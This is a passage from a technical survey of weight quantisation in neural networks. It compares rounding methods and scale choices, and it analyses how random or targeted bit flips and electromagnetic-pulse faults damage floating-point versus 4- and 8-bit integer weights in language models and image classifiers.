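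Three papers report results for plain round-to-nearest on recent models, without retraining or any correction. Kogan (2025), in *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?*, quantised Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights in small groups, using the slightly finer step $M/7.5$ at four bits. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization*, used one scale per channel but do not say whether their grid is symmetric. Amboage, Monteagudo-Lago and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them*, tested two to four bits with a maximum-based scale on a grid that also includes the most negative code. The table shows perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

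| Model and grouping | Source | Unquantised | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B, small groups | Kogan | 1.74 | 1.75 | 2.08 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, small groups | Kogan | 8.64 | 8.65 | 9.57 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B, per channel | Amboage and colleagues | 5.89 | – | 7.83 | about 1,000 | about 400,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, per channel | Amboage and colleagues | 7.14 | – | 9.61 | 436 | about 400,000 |
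| Llama-3.2-3B, blocks of 32 | Amboage and colleagues | 7.14 | – | 7.72 | 11.7 | about 800,000 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, per channel | Zheng and colleagues | 6.99 | 7.00 | 9.90 | – | about 9 million |

Rounding to 8 bits barely changes test scores. On MMLU, a four-way multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the 8-bit Qwen3-8B-Base scored 76.6%, compared with 76.7% for the original. Kogan's 8-bit models scored within 0.15 points of their originals on six other tests, and some scored slightly higher.

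Rounding to four bits noticeably worsens performance, usually more in small models. Kogan found that the average score fell by 3.1 points for the 1-billion-weight Llama, 1.8 points for the 8-billion one and only 0.1 for the 405-billion one. The losses are greater with one scale per channel. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base lost 6.5 points on MMLU and the 0.6-billion-weight version lost 16.4. But larger models don't always lose less. The perplexity of the 14-billion-weight version more than doubled, from 6.38 to 14.0, a worse result than the 8-billion one's.

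The damage can be concentrated in one layer, as it was in Kogan's 70-billion-weight Llama. Rounding to four bits raised the model's perplexity from 3.94 to 8.19, although its average test score fell by only 1.2 points. Keeping three of the four weight matrices in the first layer at eight bits, and everything else at four, brought accuracy almost back to normal and added less than 0.05 bits per weight. Nobody could have told from a signal-to-noise ratio averaged over the whole model that one of its 80 layers needed different treatment.

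At three bits, whether the model works at all depends on how the weights are grouped. Llama-3.2-3B has a perplexity of 436 with one scale per channel and 11.7 with one per block of 32 weights. *The Geometry of LLM Quantization* (2025) reports a similarly moderate loss for Qwen3-8B, from 9.73 to 16.30, at an average of 3.125 bits per weight, which is what 3-bit codes with one 16-bit scale per 128 weights would take. But smaller blocks don't always help. When Amboage and colleagues reduced the blocks from 32 weights to 16, perplexity fell from 102 to 21 for a 3-billion-weight Qwen-2.5 model but rose from 11.7 to about 4,000 for Llama-3.2-3B. At three bits, small changes to the grid seem to be enough to make a model fail.

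Rounding to 2 bits fails in every case. A perplexity of 400,000 is worse than guessing evenly among all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary. Zheng and colleagues' 2-bit models scored between 23% and 25% on MMLU, no better than chance, even with small blocks.

Zheng and colleagues also suspect that newer models tolerate rounding less well. With the same 3-bit method, perplexity on a collection of web text rose from 9.2 to 11.6 for LLaMA3-8B but from 10.4 to 23.8 for Qwen3-8B-Base. They hypothesize that longer and better training leaves fewer redundant weights. The two model families differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

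Better rounding methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ (activation-aware weight quantisation), can recover part of the loss without changing the number format. AWQ uses sample inputs to find the most important channels and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. At four bits, GPTQ raised Qwen3-8B-Base's MMLU score from 70.2% to 72.7% and AWQ raised it to 73.8%, but at two bits both left it at chance.

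### How much a better scale recovers

The maximum-based scale causes most of the collapse at three bits. Amboage and colleagues kept plain rounding and one scale per channel, but chose each scale to minimise the error in the layer's output on sample text. At three bits, this reduced the perplexity of Llama-3.1-8B from about 1,000 to 8.99 and raised its average score on three reasoning tests from 38.0% to 59.9%, compared with 68.6% for the original model. At four bits, the score rose from 64.7% to 67.3%.

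Amboage and colleagues tried the simpler fix of choosing the scale that minimises the squared error of the weights, which maximises the signal-to-noise ratio. But at four bits, this scale gave Llama-3.1-8B a perplexity of about 90,000, compared with 7.83 for plain max-scaling.

The likely explanation is that clipping the largest weights adds little to the total squared error, because there are so few of them, but the model's output may depend on them heavily, especially if they multiply large inputs. Max-scaling never clips, and here that mattered more than having a fine step. The decibel figures above are therefore useful for judging how the error grows as bits are removed, but unreliable for choosing between quantisers at the same bit width.

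The September 2026 comparison of scale rules under GPTQ by von Berg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It covered OPT-125M, three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3-8B at two, three, four, six and eight bits. It compared max-scaling with four rules that search for a better scale. The table gives average accuracy on six reasoning tests at three bits, with one scale per channel. The last column shows the rule that did best in all three comparisons, a search that accounts for GPTQ's corrections.

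| Model | Unquantised | Max-scaling | Best searched scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.7% | 43.8% | 59.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 47.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 49.4% | 63.8% |

The choice of scale made a difference of 14 to 19 points. At two bits, no scaling rule produced a usable model. The best perplexity for Llama-3.1-8B was 157.5, compared with 7.2 for the original.

Von Berg and colleagues also tried the step size that is theoretically optimal for Gaussian weights. On Llama-3.1-8B at three bits, it gave a perplexity of about 930,000, far worse than the 41.5 from max-scaling. They then applied a Hadamard rotation, a reversible mixing of the weights that spreads large values over many positions and leaves the layer's function unchanged. The rotated weights were close to Gaussian, and the same rule gave a perplexity of 9.2, matching the best scales found by search.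 Max-scaling also improved, to 15.4. This is good evidence that a few unusually large weights cause the high perplexities.

To check that the rules did not simply disagree more at low bit widths, the researchers moved every channel's scale up or down by 5% and measured the effect on the model's log-loss. For the Llama and Qwen models, the effect was 8 to 96 times smaller at six bits than at four. However, Llama-3.1-8B was more sensitive at four bits than at three on one of the two test collections.

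### Rounding error beside bit errors

A model that works well at eight bits has shown that it tolerates a disturbance to nearly all of its weights. It is tempting to conclude that it will also tolerate a few flipped bits, but the two disturbances differ enormously in size. The measurements by Stutz and colleagues on an 8-bit image classifier, quoted earlier for a 1% error rate, show the gap at lower rates too:

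| Disturbance | SNR |
|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 33.6 dB |
| Rounding plus random flips in 0.01% of bits | 19.2 dB |
| Rounding plus random flips in 0.1% of bits | 9.3 dB |
| Rounding plus random flips in 1% of bits | about −0.7 dB |

They quantised the network after training for this comparison. Quantisation-aware training would have left the weights already on the grid, so the rounding error would have been zero. The 33.6 dB is 7 dB below the Gaussian figure for $M = 4\sigma$, so the quantiser's range probably reached about nine standard deviations from zero.

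The gap between rounding and flips follows from the place values of the bits. A flip in the bit worth $2^k$ moves the weight by $2^k\Delta$, so at bit error rate $p$ the flips add a mean squared error of about

$$p\,\Delta^2\,(1 + 4 + 16 + \dots + 4^{n-1}) = \frac{p\,\Delta^2\,(4^n-1)}{3}$$

Dividing the flip error by the rounding error, Δ²/12, gives a ratio of $4p(4^n-1)$. For 8-bit codes and a flip rate of $p$ = 1%, that is about 2,600, or 34.2 dB. The measured gap is 34.3 dB, and the predictions for the two lower rates are equally close.

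At four bits the ratio for the same $p$ is only about 10, mainly because the rounding error is much larger. Random flips produce as much error power as 4-bit rounding at a bit error rate of about 0.1%, and as much as 8-bit rounding at just 0.0004%. Surviving 8-bit rounding is therefore very weak evidence that a model can tolerate bit errors. Surviving 4-bit rounding looks like stronger evidence, since the rounding error is as powerful as the error from a substantial number of flips.

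Rounding and random bit flips can do different amounts of harm even when their errors have equal power. Four-bit rounding changes nearly every weight, but by at most half a step, and most of these errors cancel when a neuron sums thousands of them. Randomly flipping 0.01% of the bits in an 8-bit model leaves 99.92% of the weights unchanged, but it can move one of the others by 128 steps, slightly more than the group maximum. These large errors are too few to cancel much, so the result depends on which weights they hit.

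Rounding error is fixed for a given set of stored weights, so an engineer can test the quantised model once and reject it if its accuracy is too low. GPTQ can offset the error for the same reason. Quantisation-aware training lets the network adapt to rounding errors because, as Stutz and colleagues point out, they change little between updates late in training. Random bit flips differ from chip to chip, so there is no particular error to cancel.

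Networks with similar clean accuracy can differ greatly in their resistance to bit errors. Stutz and colleagues trained two 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with a single scale for the whole network and one with a scale per layer, simulating the rounding during training in both cases. Without bit errors, the single-scale network misclassified 4.6% of the test images and the per-layer network 4.4%. With random flips in 0.05% of the bits, the error rates were 86% and 5.5%, respectively.

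## How far can one flipped bit move a weight?

A single flipped bit can multiply a floating-point weight by 2¹²⁸. In a max-scaled integer code of four or eight bits, the worst flip moves the weight by about the group maximum $M$. Researchers disagree about whether using fewer integer bits helps or hurts a model's resistance to flips, and the answer depends on how they count the flips.

### Flipping the bits of 0.05

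The weight 0.05 in the four-weight group [0.50, −0.31, 0.05, −0.02] is 1.6 × 2⁻⁵ in floating point, so its exponent field in FP32 and BF16 holds 127 − 5 = 122, or 01111010 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit to 1 adds 128 to the field and multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸, giving about 1.7 × 10³⁷. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one adds 16 to the field and multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, giving about 3,277.

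The 8-bit code for this weight is 13, or 00001101. The top bit is worth −128, so switching it on gives −115 and the weight becomes −0.45. The 4-bit code is 1, or 0001. Switching on its top bit gives −7 and the weight becomes −0.50.

| Format | Flipped bit | New value | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32, BF16 | Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁷ | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 3,277 | 3,277 |
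| Any of the three | Sign bit | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Any of the three | Top mantissa bit | 0.034 | 0.016 |
| 8-bit code | Top (sign) bit | −0.453 | 0.504 |
| 8-bit code | Lowest bit | 0.047 | 0.004 |
| 4-bit code | Top (sign) bit | −0.500 | 0.571 |
| 4-bit code | Lowest bit | 0 | 0.071 |

The integer distances start from the rounded values, 0.051 and 0.071.

Flipping the sign bit negates a floating-point weight, but in two's complement it adds or subtracts a fixed amount, so small weights jump to nearly the group maximum in magnitude and the largest ones drop to almost zero. For instance, the weight 0.50 has the 8-bit code 127, and a sign-bit flip changes that code to −1, which represents −0.004.

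### Why one floating-point bit is so dangerous

Ko and colleagues work out the effect of each kind of flip for BF16, and the same rules hold for FP32 and FP16. A sign flip changes the weight by twice its magnitude. A mantissa flip changes it by at most half its magnitude, and even flipping every mantissa bit cannot change it by more than its full magnitude. Flipping an exponent bit with place value $2^j$ multiplies the weight by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Division is fairly harmless because it only shrinks the weight towards zero.

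Almost all trained weights are smaller than 2 in magnitude and have a 0 in the top exponent bit, so flipping that bit nearly always multiplies the weight rather than dividing it. In FP32 and BF16, the next three exponent bits are 1 for any weight between about 0.00003 and 2, so flipping one of them shrinks the weight to almost zero. For a weight of 0.05, the worst flip among the remaining exponent bits multiplies it by 16, to 0.8. Only the top exponent bit is therefore catastrophic, which is one bit out of 16 in BF16 or one out of 32 in FP32.

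Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight between 1 and 2 fills the exponent field with ones, so the weight becomes infinite or "not a number". The same flip turns a weight of exactly zero into 2.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) also identifies the top exponent bit as the most dangerous, although its experiments injected faults into a language model's computations, not its stored weights. In FP16, only flips of that bit caused a collapse. BF16 was more vulnerable, as one would expect, since flipping the top exponent bit changes a value by a factor of 2¹²⁸ in BF16 and 2¹⁶ in FP16.

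Breier and colleagues measured how far physical faults spread the weights of image classifiers by firing electromagnetic pulses at a memory chip that held parts of the models. In one block of FP32 weights, the range grew from [−1.04, 0.76] to about ±3.4 × 10³⁸. On average, a pulse widened the range by a factor of about 10³⁹ in FP32 and 10⁶ in FP16. It also turned about 1.3% of the FP32 weights in a block into "not a number", compared with 0.1% in FP16. The pulses overwrote whole bytes, so these figures describe heavier corruption than single bit flips.

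### The rule for integer codes

Since a flip in the bit worth $2^k$ moves the weight by $2^k\Delta$, the top bit of a max-scaled code moves it by

$$2^{n-1}\Delta = M\,\frac{2^{n-1}}{2^{n-1}-1}$$

Flipping the sign bit moves a weight by 1.008$M$ at eight bits, 1.14$M$ at four, 1.33$M$ at three and 2$M$ at two. Each lower bit moves the weight half as far as the bit above it. The distance does not depend on the weight's own value, as Rahaman and Bhunia point out for sign-bit flips in 8-bit networks with one scale per layer.

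Several flips in one weight cannot do much worse than one. The code must lie between $-2^{n-1}$ and $2^{n-1}-1$, so the weight can move by at most $(2^n-1)\Delta$, which is about $2M$ at eight bits and $2.14M$ at four. This limit matters for faults that corrupt a run of neighbouring bits.

*MCEL* (Yayla and Kumar, 2026), a paper on training networks to tolerate bit errors, also describes a flip as moving the weight by a whole number of steps, always to another of the quantiser's levels. In its scheme, the $2^n$ codes exactly span the range from the smallest weight to the largest. But under max-scaling, a flip can produce the unused code $-2^{n-1}$. The corrupted weight is then outside the original group's range, at −1.008$M$ for eight bits, −1.14$M$ for four and −2$M$ for two.

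This happens whenever the sign bit of a zero flips. When a large group of Gaussian weights is rounded to 2 bits, about 95% of the codes are zero, so nearly every sign-bit flip creates a weight with twice the magnitude of any the quantiser stored.

In the experiment by Breier and colleagues, many corrupted bytes ended up as 11111110 or 11111111, about 7% of all the bytes in an 8-bit block. They attribute the integer models' better resistance partly to the second pattern, which they say clamps a weight to its maximum value. But they describe their integer weights as encoded in two's complement, where these bytes are −2 and −1. At eight bits, that puts the weight within two steps of zero, so the faults were milder than they assumed. Faults that left other patterns could have harmed the integer models more.

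### The average error over random flips

The worst flip is rare, so it helps to average over all of them. Bacellar and colleagues take a neuron with output $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, apply random flips at bit error rate $p$, and calculate the expected squared change in the output. Their Theorem 1 treats each weight as a plain $n$-bit integer $q_i$:

$$E[(y'-y)^2] = p(1-p)\,\frac{4^n-1}{3}\sum_i x_i^2 \;+\; p^2\Big(\sum_i x_i(1+2q_i)\Big)^2$$

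The first term measures scatter. Its factor $(4^n-1)/3$ is the sum of the squared place values, as in the earlier comparison of rounding error with bit errors.

The second term comes from the average change that flips make to a code. The place values of a two's complement number sum to −1, so flips change a code $q$ by $-p(1+2q)$ on average, which shrinks it by a fraction $2p$ and lowers it by $p$. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and Bacellar and colleagues warn that this term can grow with the square of the number of inputs.

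At realistic error rates, the drift rarely matters. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, all equal to 1, and codes that sum to zero, the drift term at $p$ = 1% is 0.2% of the scatter term with 8-bit codes but 48% with 4-bit codes. At $p = 10^{-5}$, it is about 0.05% even with 4-bit codes.

Theorem 2 is the floating-point version. Writing $w_i'$ for the corrupted weight, it reads

$$E[(y'-y)^2] = \sum_i x_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(w_i') + \Big(\sum_i x_i\,(E[w_i']-w_i)\Big)^2$$

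The structure is the same, but the variance now depends on the weight and is dominated by its exponent. An exponent bit with place value $2^j$ that holds a 0 multiplies the expected square of the weight by

$$(1-p) + p\cdot 2^{2\cdot 2^j}$$

In FP32 or BF16, flipping the top exponent bit contributes a factor of 2²⁵⁶ to the squared error. At small $p$, the expected squared error of the weight 0.05 is about $p$ × 2.9 × 10⁷⁴ in those formats and $p$ × 1.1 × 10⁷ in FP16. These figures exclude infinities and "not a number" values, which are some of the worst outcomes.

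An average like this poorly describes what usually happens to a floating-point model. At $p = 10^{-9}$, a layer with 16.8 million weights has a 1.7% chance of even one top exponent bit flipping, and the enormous average comes entirely from those rare cases. Integer errors are bounded, so their average is much closer to a typical result.

Theorem 3 covers quantised weights whose scale is not corrupted. A corrupted scale changes every weight in its group at once and needs separate treatment. With an intact scale, the error is the integer error multiplied by the square of the scale. This multiplication changes the comparison between bit widths.

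### The same error with the step size included

With the max-scaled step size as the scale and a small $p$, the expected squared error of one weight becomes

$$p\,M^2\,\frac{4^n-1}{3\,(2^{n-1}-1)^2}$$

An average of $pn$ bits flip in each weight, so dividing the weight's mean squared error by $pn$ gives the mean squared error of one random flip. The square root of that is a typical distance for one flip to move the weight.

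| Bit width | Sign-bit flip | Squared error per weight | Squared error per flipped bit | Typical flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.01$M$ | 1.35 $pM^2$ | 0.17 $M^2$ | 0.41$M$ |
| 4 | 1.14$M$ | 1.73 $pM^2$ | 0.43 $M^2$ | 0.66$M$ |
| 3 | 1.33$M$ | 2.33 $pM^2$ | 0.78 $M^2$ | 0.88$M$ |
| 2 | 2.00$M$ | 5.00 $pM^2$ | 2.50 $M^2$ | 1.58$M$ |

As bits are added, the error per weight levels off at 1.33 $pM^2$, and it is already close to that limit at eight bits. These figures assume the same $M$ at every width, but engineers often divide 4-bit weights into smaller groups, which lowers $M$ for most of those weights.

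### Does lower precision protect the weights?

Bacellar and colleagues list lower precision among the design features that make a network more resilient, but under max-scaling, a 4-bit weight ends up with 28% more squared error than an 8-bit one. Their integer formula seems to strongly favor lower precision because its scatter factor, $(4^n-1)/3$, is 257 times as large at eight bits (21,845) as at four (85). But the error in Theorem 1 is in units of the code. A 4-bit step is about 18 times as wide as an 8-bit step, so the same change in code produces 329 times the squared error, which slightly outweighs the smaller scatter factor.

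With $M$ = 0.50, the expected squared error of an 8-bit integer weight is 0.34$p$, compared with 1.1 × 10⁷$p$ for the weight 0.05 in FP16. Bounding the range greatly reduces the error, but removing further bits from the integer does not reduce it more. Yayla and Kumar similarly caution that reducing the bits in uniform quantisation does not necessarily make a network more tolerant, noting that low bit widths have larger steps relative to the range.

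Binary networks, whose weights are only +1 or −1, look like a counterexample. Bacellar and colleagues rank them as the most resilient of the numerical formats, but their formula gives each weight an expected squared error of about 4$p$. Since $M$ is 1, this equals 4$pM^2$, which is three times the 8-bit figure.

The ranking is easier to understand when the error is compared with the average squared weight. In a binary network, every weight has magnitude $M$, so the error is 4$p$ times that average. In an 8-bit group where $M$ is four standard deviations, it is 1.35$p$ × 16, or about 22$p$ times the average. The binary network benefits from having no weight much larger than the rest. Rounding a trained network to two bits with max-scaling does not provide this benefit, because the largest weight still sets $M$.

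### Do fewer bits amplify each flip?

Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, argue almost the opposite, that quantisation amplifies bit flips because each flip should cause a larger numerical change when weights have fewer bits. For this reason, they tested their tool, which locates corrupted parts of a language model, on an 8-bit version of Llama 3.2 3B. They cite earlier papers for the amplification claim and do not measure it themselves.

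Among integer widths, a random bit flip causes a larger error on average when the weight has fewer bits. The mean squared error is 2.6 times as large for a 4-bit weight as for an 8-bit one, and nearly 15 times as large for a 2-bit weight. The sign bit doesn't explain the difference, because flipping it moves a weight by half the range at every width.

The difference comes from the low bits. At each width in the table, exactly two bits can move a weight by at least half of $M$. An 8-bit code also has six lower bits, which receive three-quarters of random flips and do less harm. A 4-bit code has only two, which receive half of the flips, and a 2-bit code has none. Going from eight bits to four barely increases the harm from the worst flips, but it removes many of the mild ones.

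The claim fails against BF16 for the flips that matter most. Across all the bits in the format, the median flip moves a weight of 0.05 by about 0.04 in BF16, 0.05 as an 8-bit code and 0.21 as a 4-bit code. The largest flip moves it by 1.7 × 10³⁷, 0.50 and 0.57, respectively. Karamat and colleagues searched for critical bits rather than flipping bits at random, so the largest flips are the relevant ones for their experiment, and quantising to eight bits makes those far smaller.

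### Equal error rates or equal numbers of flips

Both claims about integer widths are easier to judge once it is clear what stays fixed. The table gives the expected total squared error over a whole layer, again with 16.8 million weights.

| What stays fixed | 8-bit flips | 8-bit error | 4-bit flips | 4-bit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit error rate of 10⁻⁶ | 134 | 22.7 $M^2$ | 67 | 29.1 $M^2$ |
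| Number of flips | 100 | 16.9 $M^2$ | 100 | 43.4 $M^2$ |

At the same bit-flip rate, the 4-bit and 8-bit layers have similar error, because both receive about 34 flips in their top two bits and the extra flips in the 8-bit layer mostly land in lower bits. With the same number of flips, the 4-bit layer does clearly worse. Neither comparison favours four bits over eight. The 2-bit layer does badly in both, with 3.7 times the 8-bit layer's error at the same rate and 15 times at the same number of flips.

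Some published experiments fix the number of faults and others fix the error rate, and readers can't always tell which from a label such as "bit error rate". Hassan and Rehman (2026), in *UniCASE*, compare FP32 with their own 16-bit format, which includes error-correcting bits. At each nominal error rate they inject the same number of faults into both models, which they consider the fair comparison. Since the 16-bit model has half as many bits, its true error rate is twice the nominal one. This puts their own format at a disadvantage, so it does not inflate their results, but it makes their curves hard to compare with those from papers that fix the rate.

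For the model as a whole, the pulse experiment by Breier and colleagues is much closer to a comparison at equal numbers of flips, the harder test for narrow integers, than to one at equal rates. Each pulse hit one block of four megabytes, and they report that it changed between 6.0% and 7.5% of the bits there in every format. The image classifier VGG-11 fills 127 such blocks in FP32 and 16 in INT4. One pulse therefore flipped a similar number of bits in either version but reached about eight times as large a share of the INT4 model.

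### From flip size to damage

A large change in a weight does no harm if the network hardly uses that weight. Rahaman and Bhunia estimate the damage from one flip as the product of two factors:

$$\text{damage} \approx \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right| \times \text{flip size}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, and the derivative is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight. For bit $k$ of an integer code the flip size is $2^k\Delta$. (Their paper uses the symbol Δ for the sign-bit flip itself, which is 128 steps.)

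Within a layer that has a single scale, flipping the sign bit moves every weight by the same amount, so the gradient alone determines which flips matter, and gradients vary widely. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the most sensitive 1% of weights account for 19.5% of the total estimated damage. The most sensitive weight has at least 10,000 times the estimated damage of the median one. A random flip will usually hit a weight of little importance, but an attacker can search for the most sensitive weights.

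The formula is a linear approximation, so it may be inaccurate for a change as large as $M$. Rahaman and Bhunia therefore checked it by flipping real sign bits one at a time. The estimate is good at finding dangerous weights. Flipping the 1,000 weights with the highest estimates raised the loss by 0.0069 per flip on average, and the worst 100 flips raised it by 0.031. Flipping 1,000 random weights caused no measurable change.

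The approximation is less reliable as a target for training. Fine-tuning the network to reduce the gradients of its most sensitive weights cut the share of weights above the danger threshold from 1% to 0.35% at the strongest setting, but the 100 worst actual flips were as harmful as before. Fine-tuning that instead limited the largest weights in each layer halved the average flip size and reduced the damage from the worst flips from 0.031 to 0.012. In this network at least, reducing gradients without also reducing flip size gave no real protection. The approximation is meaningless for a floating-point weight that jumps to 10³⁷.

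Post-training quantisation affects the two factors very differently. Rounding to eight bits barely changes the weights or the network's outputs, so the gradients should stay nearly the same, though this is inferred rather than measured. The inference is weaker at four bits, where the rounding error is much larger, and unreliable at two.

Integer rounding removes the flip that multiplies a weight by 2¹²⁸, but it gives every weight, however small, two bits that can each move it by at least half the group maximum. A sign-bit flip moves the weight 0.05 five times as far in the 8-bit code as in BF16.

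## Do random bit errors hurt quantised models less than floating-point ones?

Published comparisons agree that models with integer weights usually survive random bit errors that ruin floating-point versions of the same model. Most of the difference comes from errors in the top exponent bit of the floating-point weights. The comparisons are much less clear on whether 4-bit integers do better than 8-bit ones. A 16-bit floating-point format with a short exponent also provides much of the benefit.

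### One hundred random flips

Rakin and colleagues ran an early test in 2019, mainly to show that an attacker has to choose bits carefully. They rounded the weights of a trained ImageNet ResNet-18 to eight bits, without retraining, and flipped 100 of the 93.5 million weight bits at random. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points from 69.5%. In the floating-point version, flipping the top exponent bit of one random weight made the network useless.

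These two tests are not matched, because the first flipped bits at random and the second flipped only the most dangerous bit. But we can easily estimate the result of a matched test. One bit in 32 of an FP32 weight is the top exponent bit, so 100 random flips would hit at least one top exponent bit with a probability of 96%. At equal error rates the floating-point network would do even worse, because it has four times as many bits as the quantised one. It would receive about 400 flips, and about 12 of those would land on a top exponent bit. Random flips are therefore still far more dangerous in floating point, as long as most hits on a top exponent bit are about as destructive as the one in the experiment.

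### Two flips in a language model

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this question in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, which compares the effects of corrupting stored weights in several formats of the same model. In each run, they flipped two random bits in a randomly chosen weight from the model's linear layers, ran the model on a test item and then restored the bits. They flipped two bits because they assume that error-correcting codes repair single-bit errors.

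The model was Qwen2.5-7B, in BF16 and in 8-bit and 4-bit versions produced with GPTQ. The experiment fixed the number of bit flips, and GPTQ involves no retraining. On four multiple-choice tests, both integer versions kept nearly 100% of their fault-free accuracy, while the BF16 version lost noticeably more. Each version's score is relative to its own fault-free accuracy, so the comparison excludes any accuracy lost to the rounding itself.

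Small disturbances often don't change a model's score on multiple-choice tests, because the model only has to rank the correct option first. Faults did the most harm when the models had to write out solutions to school mathematics problems. On those problems, the unquantised Qwen2.5-7B lost 13.1% of its accuracy after two bit flips in one weight, the largest loss in the study.

That figure is close to the loss we would expect if nearly every flip of the top exponent bit spoiled the answer and other flips did little, because two random flips in a 16-bit weight include that bit 12.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues found that this bit accounted for the largest share of wrong answers. Some of those flips must leave the answer intact, however, because Falcon3-7B, another model of similar size, lost only 9.4% on the same problems. The integer versions were tested only on multiple-choice questions,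 so their advantage on long written answers is likely but unmeasured.

Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights were about equally resilient to the same number of flips, which led Sun and colleagues to conclude that scale does not matter. That is true per fault, but at a fixed bit error rate the largest model would have about 21 times as many faults as the smallest. A fixed error rate would also have widened the gap between formats, since the 4-bit version has roughly a quarter as many bits as the BF16 one.

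### Faults in the computation

*Not All Errors Are Equal* ranks quantised integers as the best at recovering from errors, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. Sun and colleagues also found FP16 the most resilient of the floating-point formats and BF16 the least. However, the ranking in *Not All Errors Are Equal* comes from single flips in intermediate results rather than stored weights. A flip in an intermediate result directly affects one step of the computation, whereas a corrupted weight is used for every token until someone reloads the model. The ranking also comes without accuracy figures for each format, so it doesn't show how large the gaps are.

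One experiment in the same paper does measure the benefit of integers. The researchers took Phi-3.5-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion weights, and switched one type of layer to 8-bit integer arithmetic without retraining, leaving the rest in FP16. They chose the layer that reduces each block's widened internal representation to its normal width, because it had proved the most sensitive to errors. The table shows accuracy with and without a single bit flip while the model computes the first answer token.

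| Test | Version | No fault | One flip | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | All FP16 | 85.2% | 81.8% | 3.4 points |
| ARC (school science) | One layer type in INT8 | 84.4% | 83.0% | 1.4 points |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | All FP16 | 84.0% | 79.4% | 4.7 points |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | One layer type in INT8 | 82.9% | 81.7% | 1.2 points |

Changing this one layer type removed more than half of the damage and cost about one point of clean accuracy.

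The paper also reports results for flips in stored weights, but only for FP16. Averaged over 13 tests, Phi-3.5-mini scored 65.5% without faults, 64.0% with one flip in a random weight and 61.9% with two flips in the same weight. The second flip roughly doubled both the loss in score and the chance of hitting the top exponent bit, which rose from 1 in 16 to 1 in 8, so these results fit the same explanation as the Qwen ones.

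### Small networks at a fixed error rate

Bacellar and colleagues fixed the bit error rate instead. Their main experiments used small networks, typically with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, on four tasks: recognising handwritten digits, items of clothing and spoken keywords, and detecting abnormal machine sounds. They tested about 100 random patterns of bit flips at each error rate. The FP32 and FP16 networks collapsed at around $p = 10^{-5}$, while binary networks stayed usable up to about $10^{-3}$. At $p = 10^{-3}$, the FP32 and FP16 networks had lost roughly 62 points of accuracy on average.

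The number of top exponent bits predicts the error rate at which the collapse should begin. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a network with 256 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has about 203,000 weights. Each weight has one top exponent bit in both FP32 and FP16. At $p = 10^{-5}$, about two of those bits flip on average, compared with 0.2 at $10^{-6}$. Having the same number of top exponent bits would also explain why the two formats fail at about the same error rate even though FP32 has twice as many bits overall.

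The same count suggests a simpler explanation for another result in the paper. At $p = 10^{-5}$, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons lost nearly 40 points on the digits, while one with 64 remained robust. The wide network should have about eight flipped top exponent bits on average, and the narrow one about 0.5, which could by itself account for most of the difference. Bacellar and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the drift term in their formulas, which can grow with the square of a neuron's number of inputs.

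The wide network lost only 40 points after eight such flips, so many of them must do little harm. One likely reason is that its hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces a negative weighted sum with zero. A weight that becomes hugely negative usually just sets its neuron's output to zero, whereas a hugely positive one passes an enormous number to the next layer. Flips in weights attached to pixels that are blank in nearly every image also do nothing. In a separate test, Bacellar and colleagues found that networks with ReLUs failed earliest and those with a step function, whose output has only two possible values, lasted longest.

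Their experiments are weaker evidence about how integer formats rank against each other. They say that resilience strictly increases as precision falls, but the error rates they quote are for the floating-point and binary networks. Under max-scaling, the flip-size arithmetic gives no reason to expect four-bit weights to be more resilient than eight-bit ones at the same error rate. That arithmetic does not apply exactly to their integer networks, which used asymmetric quantisation with one scale per layer.

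It is also unclear from the description of the set-up whether the integer networks were trained with the rounding in place. Binary networks normally are, because replacing trained weights with their signs would discard too much information. The binary networks' resilience may therefore come partly from having learned different weights.

A radiation experiment by Libano and colleagues, which Breier and colleagues describe, shows why it matters whether a test fixes the rate of bit flips or their number. It compared a binary image classifier with a full-precision one on programmable chips. The binary network was about 39% less sensitive to radiation overall, but a slightly larger share of its faults led to a wrong classification. A smaller model has fewer bits for radiation to hit, and giving both networks the same number of flips would have removed that advantage.

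### Heavy corruption from an electromagnetic pulse

The pulse experiment by Breier and colleagues tested much heavier damage than a few scattered flips. They corrupted the weights of four ImageNet classifiers one four-megabyte block at a time, then read each damaged block back and ran the model on an ordinary GPU, so the faults affected only the stored weights. They had quantised the trained models with symmetric per-channel scales and GPTQ, without retraining. Before any faults, the 4-bit models' accuracy was within about 1.5 points of the FP32 models'.

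Accuracy after the pulse depended on both the format and the position of the block. Chance is 0.1%.

| Model and format | Blocks in the model | First part hit | Middle hit | Last part hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, FP32 | 127 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, FP16 | 64 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
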